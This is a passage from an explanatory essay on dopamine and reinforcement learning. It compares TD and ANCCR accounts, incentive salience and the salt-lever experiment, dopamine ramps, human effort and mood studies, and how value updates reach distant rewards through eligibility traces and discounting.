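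It is still unclear whether the signal is the δ of TD learning. The teleport experiment and the announced extra water support TD, while reward spacing and the erasure of memories support ANCCR, and each theory needs added assumptions to explain the other's strongest evidence. Most of the experiments supporting ANCCR come from one laboratory in San Francisco, and Qian and colleagues' study comes from a Harvard laboratory that has long worked within the TD framework, so replications by groups with no stake in either model would be very useful. Other researchers reject both theories. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* proposes an account based on comparing rates of reward, without trials or stored values.

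For a theory of motivation, it matters more whether dopamine makes a cue attractive in itself or only links it to a reward such as sucrose. If the cue is only linked to sucrose, it attracts an animal that wants sucrose but should leave a sated one indifferent. Licking, the usual measure in these experiments, does not reliably distinguish the two. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* found that when extra rewards weakened a cue's connection with water, the amount of licking followed the dopamine response to the cue and not the cue's value in a TD model. If so, the dopamine burst helps produce the licking that researchers have used to infer what the animal learned.

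## How does a predicted reward become a motive to act?

When a rat turns left at a junction and the result is better than predicted, the prediction error makes it more likely to turn left the next time it gets there. But a motive has to affect what the rat does now. The TD rule alone does not specify how fast the rat should run, how much effort a piece of cheese is worth, or why the rat should set off at all.

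Blocking dopamine can make a trained animal slower to seek a reward before it has learned anything new, which would not happen if dopamine only drove learning. *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (McClure, Daw and Montague, 2003) discusses an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp in which rats had learned to run along a one-armed maze for sugar water. The experimenters then either blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens or inhibited the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. The rats ran far more slowly and moved about less even in the start box. But when placed at the bottle, they drank as much in 30 seconds as they normally did. In some sense they still wanted the sugar, but they made much less effort to get it.

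### Letting the error push

McClure and colleagues proposed that the dopamine signal does two jobs at once. It corrects stored values, as in ordinary TD learning, and it also tips the animal toward whatever action it is considering. In their model a simulated rat thinks of one possible step at a time, works out the prediction error δ that the step would produce, and takes the step with probability

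P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

Here m sets how strongly the error affects the choice, and b represents the drug's effect, which is to subtract a constant from the dopamine signal. In a well-trained rat, a step toward the sugar is about as good as expected, so δ is close to 0. If m is 4, the undrugged rat takes the step with probability 0.5 each time it considers it. If the drug subtracts 0.5, the probability falls to 0.12, and the rat has to consider the step about eight times, on average, before taking it. The drug therefore slows the rat down while leaving its stored values unchanged.

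The same subtraction also explains a slower effect. Wise and colleagues gave rats low doses of a dopamine blocker, and the rats ran normally on the first day of testing. On the second day of testing, a week later, they slowed from trial to trial, much like rats that had stopped finding food in the goal box. In the model, food that arrives as predicted should produce an error of 0. With the low dose it produces, say, −0.2, so the rat learns from each full meal as if it had been smaller than predicted.

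This theory explains both the sudden and the gradual effects with one signal. However, McClure and colleagues concede that the basic model gives no reason why the drug should spare drinking, since licking is also an action. They suggest that consuming food is automatic enough not to need dopamine. It is also odd for an error to motivate action, because the errors shrink as an animal learns its route. A trained rat in this model therefore keeps going mainly because turning back would produce a negative error.

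### The cost of sloth

McClure and colleagues treat speed as a by-product of many small decisions to go or wait. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) instead model an animal that chooses how quickly to perform each action. They were interested in the background, or tonic, level of dopamine rather than the brief bursts and dips discussed so far.

Acting fast is tiring, but acting slowly also has a cost, because time spent on one action is time in which the animal could have been earning something else. If an action takes τ seconds, these two costs add up to

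C/τ + R × τ

where C measures how hard it is to hurry and R is the average reward, after costs, that the animal gets per second in this environment. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best time of

τ = √(C/R)

Suppose C is 4. The table shows the total cost of one action in a poor environment (R = 1) and a rich one (R = 4).

| Seconds taken | Cost of hurrying | Total cost when R is 1 | Total cost when R is 4 |
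|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | **8** |
| 2 | 2 | **4** | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

The best time is two seconds in the poor environment and one second in the rich one, so four times the reward makes it worth working twice as fast. (The formula is exact when rewards depend on the number of responses. When they depend partly on elapsed time, the calculation is messier, but richer environments still favour speed.)

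The formula does not include the action's own payoff, so a hungry rat should do everything faster, even grooming. Each second of grooming delays its return to food, which hunger has made more valuable. Psychologists had long noticed that hungry animals are generally jumpy, and this explains why being jumpy might be worth the energy.

Niv and colleagues propose that the tonic dopamine level represents R. In the example of the light and the juice, the errors on every trial added up to 1, the value of the juice, however training had divided them between cue and reward. Dopamine that slowly accumulated from the bursts would therefore track the average reward. Niv and colleagues don't think accumulation alone can explain the tonic level, because the level also has to change as soon as an animal becomes hungry, before the animal has earned anything in that state.

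A simulation of dopamine loss reduced R by 60 per cent and left everything else unchanged. By the formula, each action should then take about 58 per cent longer. The simulated rats pressed a lever less often, and the drop was clearest when each pellet required many presses, as it is in real rats with dopamine damage. Every press slowed by a similar proportion, but rats that earn a pellet with each press spend most of the session eating, which the damage does not slow, so their total number of presses hardly changes.

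The theory also distinguishes dopamine's immediate effects from its effects through learning. In one task, a rat can climb a barrier to reach four pellets or walk freely to one. Healthy hungry rats usually climb, while rats that have lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens come to prefer the single pellet. Niv and colleagues predict that on the very first trial after the loss, a rat should still choose the barrier but act more slowly. Its preference should change only later, as weakened dopamine bursts reduce the value it has learned to assign to the four pellets.

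The average reward, R, can explain how vigorously an animal acts but not which action it chooses. If a rat that presses a lever for food becomes thirsty instead of hungry, a change in R can alter its pace immediately, but in this model the rat still has to learn by experience that a different action brings water.

### Wanting, liking and learning

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), University of Michigan psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson had already offered an account in which motivation has a direction. They argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, the pull they exert at the moment, but produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that predicts it. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. A person can "want" a cigarette on seeing a lighter while preferring not to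 smoke.

Researchers measure how much rats like a taste by watching how they react to it. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads after an unpleasant one. According to McClure and colleagues, interfering with dopamine leaves these reactions to food unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine produces pleasure.

McClure and colleagues identified incentive salience with the value that TD learning stores, which they thought gave it a mathematical form. Berridge's group disagreed, arguing that how strongly a cue motivates an animal depends both on what the animal has learned and on the state of its body and brain when it meets the cue again. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to two earlier psychologists. Dalbir Bindra suggested in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating properties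 of their rewards, and Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that hunger or thirst amplifies those properties, so that the smell of food is more enticing before lunch than after it.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a small change to the TD value. They let a factor κ (kappa) adjust the reward r that a cue has come to predict:

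pull of the cue = (r adjusted by κ) + γV(next)

When the animal's state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger, or a drug that excites the dopamine system, raises κ, and a full stomach lowers it. Usually κ multiplies the reward r, so a hungry animal feels the same pull more strongly. But multiplying by a positive κ can't make a negative reward positive, so when a cue goes from repulsive to attractive, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead. If r is −1 and log κ is 2, the adjusted reward is +1.

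This separation lets "wanting" rise without any change in how much the animal expects to enjoy the reward. Berridge's group uses it to explain addiction. They argue that repeated drug use leaves the dopamine system over-reactive, so a drug cue can trigger intense "wanting" in someone who knows that the drug is no longer very pleasant.

### A repulsive cue that became attractive

A change from repulsion to attraction would be the clearest evidence against stored values, and Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) looked for one in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. When one lever appeared with a particular sound, salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A different lever and sound came before sugar solution, and a third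 lever predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon nibbled at the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the salt lever without the solution. The rats went straight to it on its first appearance and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever, so salt deficiency had not just made them more interested in levers in general.

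When the experimenters later gave the rats the solution, they reacted mostly with signs of pleasure. Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted the concentrated solution again.

A single stored value cannot do this. Suppose training has given the salt lever a value of −1. The injections change the rat's body but give it no new experience of the lever or the salt, so when the lever reappears, its value is still −1 and the rat should retreat. When no salt arrives, the prediction error would be 0 − (−1) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value would rise to −0.5, then −0.25, and so on towards 0, so at best the rat would learn to be indifferent to the lever. Including average reward does not help, because a higher R would only make the rat retreat faster.

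Dopamine's role is less certain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge counted cells containing Fos, a protein that marks recent neural activity. When salt-deficient rats encountered the salt cue, counts in the ventral tegmental area were more than 450 per cent above normal, but Fos also appears in cells that do not release dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt according to the animal's sodium balance, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. If blocking them also has no effect on the response to salt cues, something other than dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens must make the lever attractive.

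### Can TD learning accommodate the salt result?

A TD theorist can reply that the model used the wrong reward, since the mathematics doesn't require a mouthful of salt to be worth the same every time. In a homeostatic model, reward is the amount by which an outcome brings the body closer to its ideal state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful adds 2. A rat at 10 ends up 2 units too high, so its reward is −2. A rat at 5 goes from 5 units below the ideal to 3 below, so its reward is +2. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* reports that such a learner approaches or avoids sodium depending on its concentration, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a similar design to model how dopamine responses to salt depend on need.

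This explains why a deficient rat enjoys salt when it tastes it, but not why the rats approached the lever before tasting salt in that state. The theorist could add bodily state to the description of the situation, so that "lever while deficient" has a separate value from "lever while healthy". But the rats had never encountered the lever while deficient. If the value of that situation starts at 0, they should ignore the lever, and if they generalise from the healthy state, they should avoid it.

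A model can explain the rat's behavior if it stores a prediction of the outcome and calculates the outcome's value when the cue appears. The rat learns that the lever predicts a salty taste, and its brain multiplies the predicted saltiness by the current value of salt, which is negative in a healthy rat and positive in a salt-deficient one. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* takes a related approach, in which the usefulness of salt depends on the animal's physiological state, including a state it has never experienced. TD learning could supply the prediction, because the generalized prediction error described earlier for chocolate and vanilla milk trains predictions of sensory features in the same way as predictions of reward. But accepting this explanation means giving up the claim that the pull of a cue is a stored value.

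Robinson and Berridge accept that their rats needed a kind of model, a memory that the lever leads to a salty taste. They distinguish this from ordinary planning, because in some earlier experiments rats did not pursue actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while salt-deficient. They suggest that their own rats did not need that experience because they had a distinctive cue, which the brain can make attractive in itself.

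The result shows that an animal can be drawn to something that has never rewarded it, which helps explain how people can be drawn to goals they have never reached. However, the rats did not have to learn that salt is good for a deficient body, because they had evolved an appetite for it. People have no such appetite for becoming a surgeon, so the attraction of that ambition must have another source. One attempt to explain it is Steven Byrnes's account of valence, which he describes as the signal that makes a thought or plan attractive or aversive.

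### Dopamine ramps

In 2013 Howe and colleagues reported a third pattern of dopamine signaling, besides the brief burst and the steady background level. In rats running through mazes, dopamine in the striatum rose gradually as they approached the reward, even when they knew the route well. Researchers call this rise a ramp. It behaves as we might expect a motive to, building as the goal gets closer. But it is a problem for TD learning, because on a familiar route every step is predictable and the prediction error should be zero.

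The simplest interpretation of dopamine ramps is that they track value itself, but experiments in mice suggest that they track how quickly value is changing. A value signal would also ramp up, since with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward worth 1 has a value of 0.35 ten steps away, 0.59 five steps away and 0.9 one step away. In the teleport experiment, however, the jump in dopamine was brief, whereas a value signal should have stepped up to a new level and continued from there. Moving the mice faster through the virtual corridor also made the ramp steeper, as expected if dopamine tracks the rate of change.

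Defenders of the prediction-error account then have to explain why the error persists. Some have suggested that animals keep forgetting part of what they learned, others that they are unsure where they are until they see the next stretch of the route. A model from 2026 instead traces the error to two sources of value. One is the stored value that TD learning builds slowly. The other is an inferred value, which the animal works out from a world model, for instance by combining the size of the reward with its distance from the goal. The model's error is

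δ = r + γ × [mixture of inferred and stored value](next) − stored value(now)

The inferred value contributes to the target but not to the prediction subtracted from it, because the error is meant to correct the stored value. Suppose an animal has just found a reward worth 1, has stored no values yet, and the target weights stored and inferred values equally. With γ at 0.9, the error ramps up as the animal approaches the goal, from 0.27 at five steps away to 0.36 at two steps and 0.41 at one step. Once the stored values match the inferred ones, the error is zero everywhere and the ramp disappears.

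This fits several observations. Guru and colleagues found that ramps appeared within a few trials in a new environment, faded over long training, and returned when the experimenters swapped the rewards at the two ends of a track. Krausz and colleagues found that a reward at one location raised the ramp on the rat's next visit, even if the rat took a different route. One-step TD learning along the first route could not produce this effect. In simulations, the mixed error also trained stored values faster than ordinary TD learning, but using inferred values on both sides of the subtraction made learning slower than using none.

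The laboratory that proposed ANCCR, the theory in which animals look back from rewards for their causes, interprets dopamine ramps as causal signals. How far back an animal should look depends on how often events occur. If rewards are frequent, the animal's memory for earlier events should be short, and only the events just before a reward will seem closely connected with it. When a series of cues marks the approach of a reward, the later cues should then evoke more dopamine than the earlier ones. If rewards are rare, memory should last longer, and the first cue can get most of the credit.

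Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, tested this in mice that heard an eight-second tone and received sucrose a second after it ended. In some sessions the tone's pitch changed steadily, showing how close the sucrose was, and in others it stayed constant. The pause between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramps appeared only when the pitch changed and the pause was short. They emerged on the first day of that condition and disappeared on the first day of the next, and a second group of nine mice that went through the conditions in a different order showed the same pattern. Within the short-pause sessions, ramps were weaker after longer pauses. Nine mice running down a virtual corridor for sucrose also had ramps only when the pauses were short, although the change took longer.

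The 2026 model has no term for the pause between trials, so it would need an addition to predict this result. ANCCR predicted the result in advance, but has more difficulty explaining ramps that fade over long training. Floeder and colleagues offer only speculative explanations for the fading, and their own mice showed stable ramps over eight days.

Their experiment also suggests that a dopamine ramp is unnecessary for vigorous pursuit of a nearby reward. The mice licked about as much during the last five seconds of the tone whether or not dopamine was ramping, and in the corridor they ran equally fast just before the reward with long and short pauses. However, the burst at the start of each trial was larger when pauses were long, so dopamine might have motivated these mice in another way. Pursuing a drop of sucrose a few seconds away may also require little motivation. In the 2026 model,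 too, the inferred values can guide the animal toward the goal without the ramp, which is a teaching signal.

### Effort and mood in people

Researchers can change people's dopamine levels with drugs and then offer them money for work. In *Amping Up Effort*, Wardle, Treadway and colleagues (2011) gave 17 healthy adults a placebo, 10 mg of amphetamine and 20 mg of amphetamine in separate sessions. Amphetamine raises dopamine levels, among other effects. The volunteers repeatedly chose between an easy button-pressing task for a small payment and a hard one for a larger payment, knowing the odds that they would be paid at all. On amphetamine they chose the hard task more often, especially when the odds of payment were poor. The drug also made them press faster, but this did not explain the change in their choices well.

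That result fits most of the theories above. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the idea that dopamine signals how much reward is lost by being slow. Healthy volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and did two tasks. In one, exerting more force finished the job sooner. In the other, the time was fixed and more force earned more money. If the idea were right, levodopa should have increased force when force saved time. It did so only when force earned money, which suggests that dopamine changes how much effort a reward seems to be worth. This counts against Niv and colleagues' proposal about what dopamine encodes, but their formula for the best speed could still be right if the brain tracks average reward another way.

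Mood is another way in which past rewards might affect present motivation. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to choose between sure amounts of money and gambles, and to report every few trials how happy they were. Total winnings did not explain the answers. A running sum did, in which recent trials counted for more than older ones:

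happiness = baseline + fading sum of (a × sure rewards + b × expected value of chosen gambles + c × prediction errors)

A gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1, so a win produces a prediction error of +1 and a loss an error of −1. The weight on the prediction error, c, was larger than the weight on the expected value, b, so the same £2 made people happier when they had expected less. The result also held for 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

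In a follow-up a year later, Rutledge and colleagues gave volunteers levodopa. The drug made them choose more gambles when they could gain something, but not when they could lose something, and it made them happier after some rewards. The task involved no learning, so dopamine seems to have affected these choices directly, as both Berridge's group and McClure and colleagues would expect.

Later tests have complicated the idea that mood sums up reward prediction errors. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a game in which players had to learn how likely each option was to pay, while the payment size varied independently. Happiness followed surprise about whether an option paid, which was useful for learning, but not surprise about how much it paid. Outside the laboratory, *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion are more strongly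 linked to prediction error than outcome* (Villano, Otto and colleagues, 2020) found that students' feelings after an exam depended more on how their grade compared with what they expected than on the grade itself.

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose a reason for keeping such a record. Good surprises often come together, as when spring makes one tree after another bear fruit, so an animal that has had several can reasonably expect more from places it has not yet visited. A good mood would raise all these expectations at once and make effort look more worthwhile. However, the gambling and exam studies measured what people felt and chose, not whether a better mood kept them working longer.

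## How far ahead can a value update reach?

The rats and mice in these experiments worked for rewards that were mostly seconds away. Someone who saves for a holiday or enters medical school works for an outcome weeks or years away. The objection that TD learning is too short-sighted to explain this combines three separate problems. Value spreads slowly backward from a reward, even if the learner gets the reward on every attempt. Discounting can make a distant reward almost worthless, even after learning is complete. And if the learner has never reached the reward, there is no value to spread or discount. Solving one of these problems may not help with the other two.

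### One step per attempt

In a simple example, a learner walks through a corridor of rooms in the same order every time and receives a reward worth 1 on leaving the last room. Each room's value starts at 0. As with the light and the juice, value moves back by at most one room per attempt.

Let V(k, n) be the value, after n attempts, of the room k steps before the reward. The TD rule then becomes

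V(k, n) = (1 − α) × V(k, n − 1) + α × γ × V(k − 1, n − 1)

For the last room, where k is 1, the reward of 1 replaces γ × V(k − 1, n − 1).

A coin that lands heads with probability α follows the same pattern. There are two ways to get at least k heads in n tosses. Either the last toss is tails and the earlier ones already include at least k heads, or the last toss is heads and the earlier ones include at least k − 1. The solution is therefore

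V(k, n) = γ^(k−1) × (chance of at least k heads in n tosses)

In the light and juice example, α was 0.5, γ was 1 and the cue came two steps before the reward. After three trials, the cue's value was 0.5, which equals the chance of getting at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin.

The first factor, γ^(k−1), is the room's final value, and the second is the fraction of it learned so far. With α at 0.1, the value of a room ten steps before the reward stays at exactly 0 for the first nine attempts. It reaches 2 per cent of its final value after 50 attempts, passes half after 97, and reaches 94 per cent after 150.

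| Steps before the reward | Attempts to reach half the final value (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 10 | 97 |
| 20 | 197 |

Spreading value back by one more step takes about 1/α more attempts, where α is the learning rate, or about ten when α is 0.1. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, one minute contains 200 steps, so spreading value back over a minute takes about 2,000 attempts.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) claims that, in general, the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. In the corridor, the number grows only in proportion to the distance when the learning rate is fixed, but it does grow exponentially when the learning rate shrinks. If the learner uses α = 1/n on its nth attempt, each value is a plain average of everything it has sampled. The coin then lands heads less and less often, and the expected number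 of heads grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Reaching half the final value takes about 8,700 attempts at ten steps and nearly 200 million at twenty. Smaller corrections help a learner average out chance, but they also make value take longer to reach distant steps.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent situations, can spread value faster. When the learner visits a situation, it sets that situation's trace to 1, then multiplies every trace by γλ at each step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When an error δ occurs, every situation's value changes by α × δ × its trace. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 makes the learner in effect learn from final outcomes.

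In the corridor, with γ at 1 and λ at 0.9, a room ten steps before the reward has a trace of 0.39 when the reward first arrives, so its value rises by 0.039 on the first attempt instead of staying at 0 until the tenth attempt. With λ at 1, every room gains 0.1 on the first attempt and passes half its final value on the seventh, however long the corridor is.

A long trace also increases variance, because it includes everything else that happens along the way. Suppose each step brings a small pleasure or annoyance, worth +1 or −1 at random. The one-step rule's correction includes one of these random values. With λ at 1, the correction for a room 100 steps before the reward includes about 100 of them, and their sum is typically about 10 in size, ten times the reward. The learner would need roughly 400 attempts to reduce that uncertainty to half the reward's value.

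*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and grasps it on the third try. If the eligibility trace left by each movement fades well within a second, the milk arrives too late to strengthen the successful movement. If the trace lasts much longer than a second, the milk strengthens the two failed movements almost as much. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last between about 200 milliseconds and two seconds, before anyone had measured them in the relevant cells.

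Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured how late dopamine can arrive and still strengthen a connection in the nucleus accumbens. They released the transmitter glutamate onto a dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals, and made the neuron fire just afterwards. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second and stimulated dopamine fibres at various delays. The spine grew, a sign of a stronger connection, only if dopamine came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate input began. The pairing must have left a temporary mark on the connection that dopamine could turn into a lasting change.

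Gerstner and colleagues compare the striatal trace with traces elsewhere in the brain. In their table, they measure delays from the end of the pairing, so the striatal limit appears one second shorter than in the original report.

| Place and type of change | Chemical that completes it | Delay that worked | Delay that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum, strengthening | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
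| Cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex, weakening | Serotonin | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus, strengthening | Dopamine | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

The hippocampal experiment bathed the tissue in dopamine for about ten minutes, so it does not show what a brief burst would do. Another kind of mark, the synaptic tag, fades over about an hour, but its known role is to help stabilise a change that has already begun. The known traces can connect a movement with its result, and perhaps one event with another a minute later, but they all fade far too soon to connect paying a deposit on a flat with moving in a month later.

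A learner could instead record the whole attempt and study it afterwards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network to predict the total reward from the full sequence of situations and actions, then give each step credit for how much it changed the prediction. If picking up a key raises the predicted total from 0.2 to 0.9, that step immediately receives a reward of 0.7, and the learner no longer has to carry value back from the locked door. This removes the delay only if the learner can store long sequences and has completed enough good and bad attempts to learn what separates them.

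### What a month of discounting costs

Even a learner that has finished learning may care little about a distant reward. At 0.3 seconds a step, a thirty-day month contains 8.64 million steps. For a reward to keep half its value over that time, γ has to satisfy

γ^8,640,000 = 0.5, so γ ≈ 1 − 0.00000008

Even a discount factor of 0.99 halves a reward's value every 21 seconds at this step length. After a month, the value would have more than 37,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Preserving half the value over a month requires a γ so close to 1 that a tiny error has a large effect. If the gap between γ and 1 were ten times too large, it would still be less than one part in a million, but the reward would keep only about a thousandth of its value.

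How close γ must be to 1 depends partly on the length of a step. If a step lasts a day, γ need only be 0.977. A brain that makes its predictions over longer steps can use an ordinary discount factor, provided it discounts once per step rather than once per fraction of a second. But the dopamine experiments all concern fast predictions, and the horizons measured in them are short.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water delivered after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded from single dopamine neurons and estimated a discount factor for each of 50 neurons from how much its response to the odour declined as the delay grew. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually. The average factor was 0.56 per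 second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the average factor, a reward loses half its value in about 1.2 seconds. At 0.98 per second, two standard deviations higher, this takes 34 seconds.

Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of their neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved through a virtual corridor toward water. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45), which suggests that a neuron's discount factor is partly a property of the cell. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar spread across regions, with the slowest dopamine dynamics in the ventral striatum and the fastest in the dorsolateral striatum.

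These figures do not put an upper limit on the brain's horizon. The longest delay in the mouse experiment was under ten seconds, which is too short to distinguish a neuron that halves a reward's value over an hour from one that halves it over a year. There is some reason to doubt that the basic circuit could discount so slowly, though. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* found that activating certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens makes dopamine neurons fire more and then less, as the subtraction γV(next) − V(now) requires. The ratio of the rise to the fall sets γ. To keep half a reward's value over a month with steps of 0.3 seconds, the rise and fall would have to match to within about one part in 12 million, a precision that would be difficult for living cells to achieve.

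### Why people discount more gently at long delays

People and animals seem to discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones, rather than by a constant proportion per unit of time. Researchers call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward delayed by D days keeps 1/(1 + D) of its value. After one day it keeps half, the same as under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.5 per day. After 30 days it still keeps 3 per cent, compared with about a billionth under exponential discounting.

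A single TD learner cannot produce this curve from the delay alone, because it applies the same γ at every step. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009) instead models many small learners, each with its own discount factor, and their combined behaviour is hyperbolic. The table shows how this works with three learners, which keep 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of a reward's value per day.

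| Delay | One learner at 0.5 | Average of three learners | 1/(1 + D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 days | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 10 days | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 30 days | 0.000000001 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

With discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a reward delayed by D days is exactly 1/(1 + D). The same mathematics gives a reason to discount this way. If discounting reflects the daily chance that a reward will fall through, someone who does not know that chance should average over the possibilities, and a reward that could survive 29 days probably has a low daily chance of falling through.

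Masset and colleagues found that exponential discounting fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting did, as this explanation requires. An earlier study had concluded that single neurons discount hyperbolically, but it used unannounced rewards for the zero-delay case, and surprise may have inflated those responses. However, the discount factors of the neurons Masset and colleagues recorded did not correlate with the mice's licking before the water, a rough measure of how the whole animal discounted.

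A mix of discount rates also helps a learner work out when a reward is due. With one discount factor, a high value could mean a small reward soon or a large one later. If the learner computes a value for each of two factors, say 0.9 and 0.5 per second, the first value divided by the second is 1.8^D for a reward D seconds away, whatever its size. Masset and colleagues could recover the delay in this way from the neurons' responses to the odours.

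However, averaging learners with short horizons does not produce a long one. At 30 days, almost all of the three-learner average comes from the learner with a discount factor of 0.9. If every dopamine neuron at least halved a reward's value for each minute of delay, no weighted average of them would give a noticeable value to a reward a month away. Some part of the system has to have a long horizon or predict over longer steps.

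### When no attempt has ever succeeded

So far, the learner has always reached the reward. Suppose instead that it gets a reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and that one wrong choice ends the attempt. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2^20, or about once in every 1,050,000 attempts. At one attempt a day, the first success would take nearly 2,900 years on average.

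Until the first success, all rewards and values are 0, so every prediction error is 0 and a TD learner learns nothing, no matter how many times it fails. A longer eligibility trace does not help because there is no error to carry back, and setting γ to 1 does not help because there is no value to preserve. ANCCR would also need a first reward before it could start learning.

The figure of a million assumes that failure has no effect. Suppose instead that each wrong choice is unpleasant, with a reward of −1. A learner that stores a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value will avoid that choice next time. Each failure therefore rules out one wrong option, and the learner can fail at most 20 times before it succeeds. The length of the sequence matters much less than whether the learner receives any signal before the end.

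Brains produce their own rewards, so they can supply some of these signals. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby in a cradle who waves her arms until she happens to catch a hanging toy. She gets no food, but the toy moves, feels interesting, and can go in her mouth. If novelty counts as reward, reaching an unfamiliar stage of a task can reinforce the choices that led there. This works best when only the right choices lead somewhere new. But a medical student can find many new and interesting things that bring her no closer to becoming a surgeon.

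Real ambitions usually fall between the two cases. A failed examination gives an early and painful signal, but someone who spends five years on a theory may get no sign of whether it is right. Punishment can teach the learner to correct the mistake, but it can also teach the learner to give up. If staying at home has a value of 0 and past attempts have given the task a negative value, a learner that judges the task as a whole will stay at home.

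### Planning a holiday

Steven Byrnes describes and then answers a common objection to TD learning. In the textbook version, each attempt extends correct behaviour back by only one short time step. Learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would therefore take ten million holidays, yet people can do it without that much experience.

His answer is that the brain can base its prediction on a thought that stays active while the situation changes, and attach value to that thought. When someone gets on a bus to a restaurant, the thought "I'm getting lunch" is active, and it is still active ten minutes later when she bites into a sandwich. If the sandwich is good, the value of "I'm getting lunch" goes up, so it is already higher the next time she gets on the bus with the same thought.

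In the corridor, every room had a separate value. Suppose instead that a single feature, the lasting thought, stays active throughout the bus ride, and that the learner's prediction is that feature's weight, w. With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, w doesn't change during the ride, because V(next) equals V(now) and the error is 0. When the sandwich arrives, the error is 1 and w rises from 0 to 0.5. This also raises the value at the start of the ride after just one lunch, because the same weight applies there. At 0.3 seconds a step, the ride lasts 2,000 steps, so the one-step rule with separate values would need 2,000 lunches before the start gained any value.

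This largely solves the problem of slow spread, as long as the same thought is present both when the plan begins and when the reward arrives. But "I'm getting lunch" is equally active on the right bus and the wrong one, so it can make the trip attractive without indicating which bus to take. The person needs other features, or a world model, to tell good steps from bad. A thought that lasts through several mistakes can also give those mistakes credit for the eventual success, as an overlong trace does for the baby's failed grasps.

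Discounting becomes less severe but does not disappear. If γ is below 1, each uneventful step produces a small negative error of −(1 − γ)w, because the learner compares the present value with a discounted copy of itself. These losses accumulate during the wait, and the final reward restores some of the value. With a small learning rate, losses and gains balance when

w = 1 / (1 + N(1 − γ))

where N is the number of uneventful steps. For the ten-minute bus ride with γ at 0.99, w settles at about 0.05. That is small, but with separate values the start of the ride would be worth about two billionths. Over a month, w would be about 0.00001. A single lasting feature thus turns exponential discounting into something close to hyperbolic, without any need for a range of discount factors, though a month is still too long for γ at 0.99.

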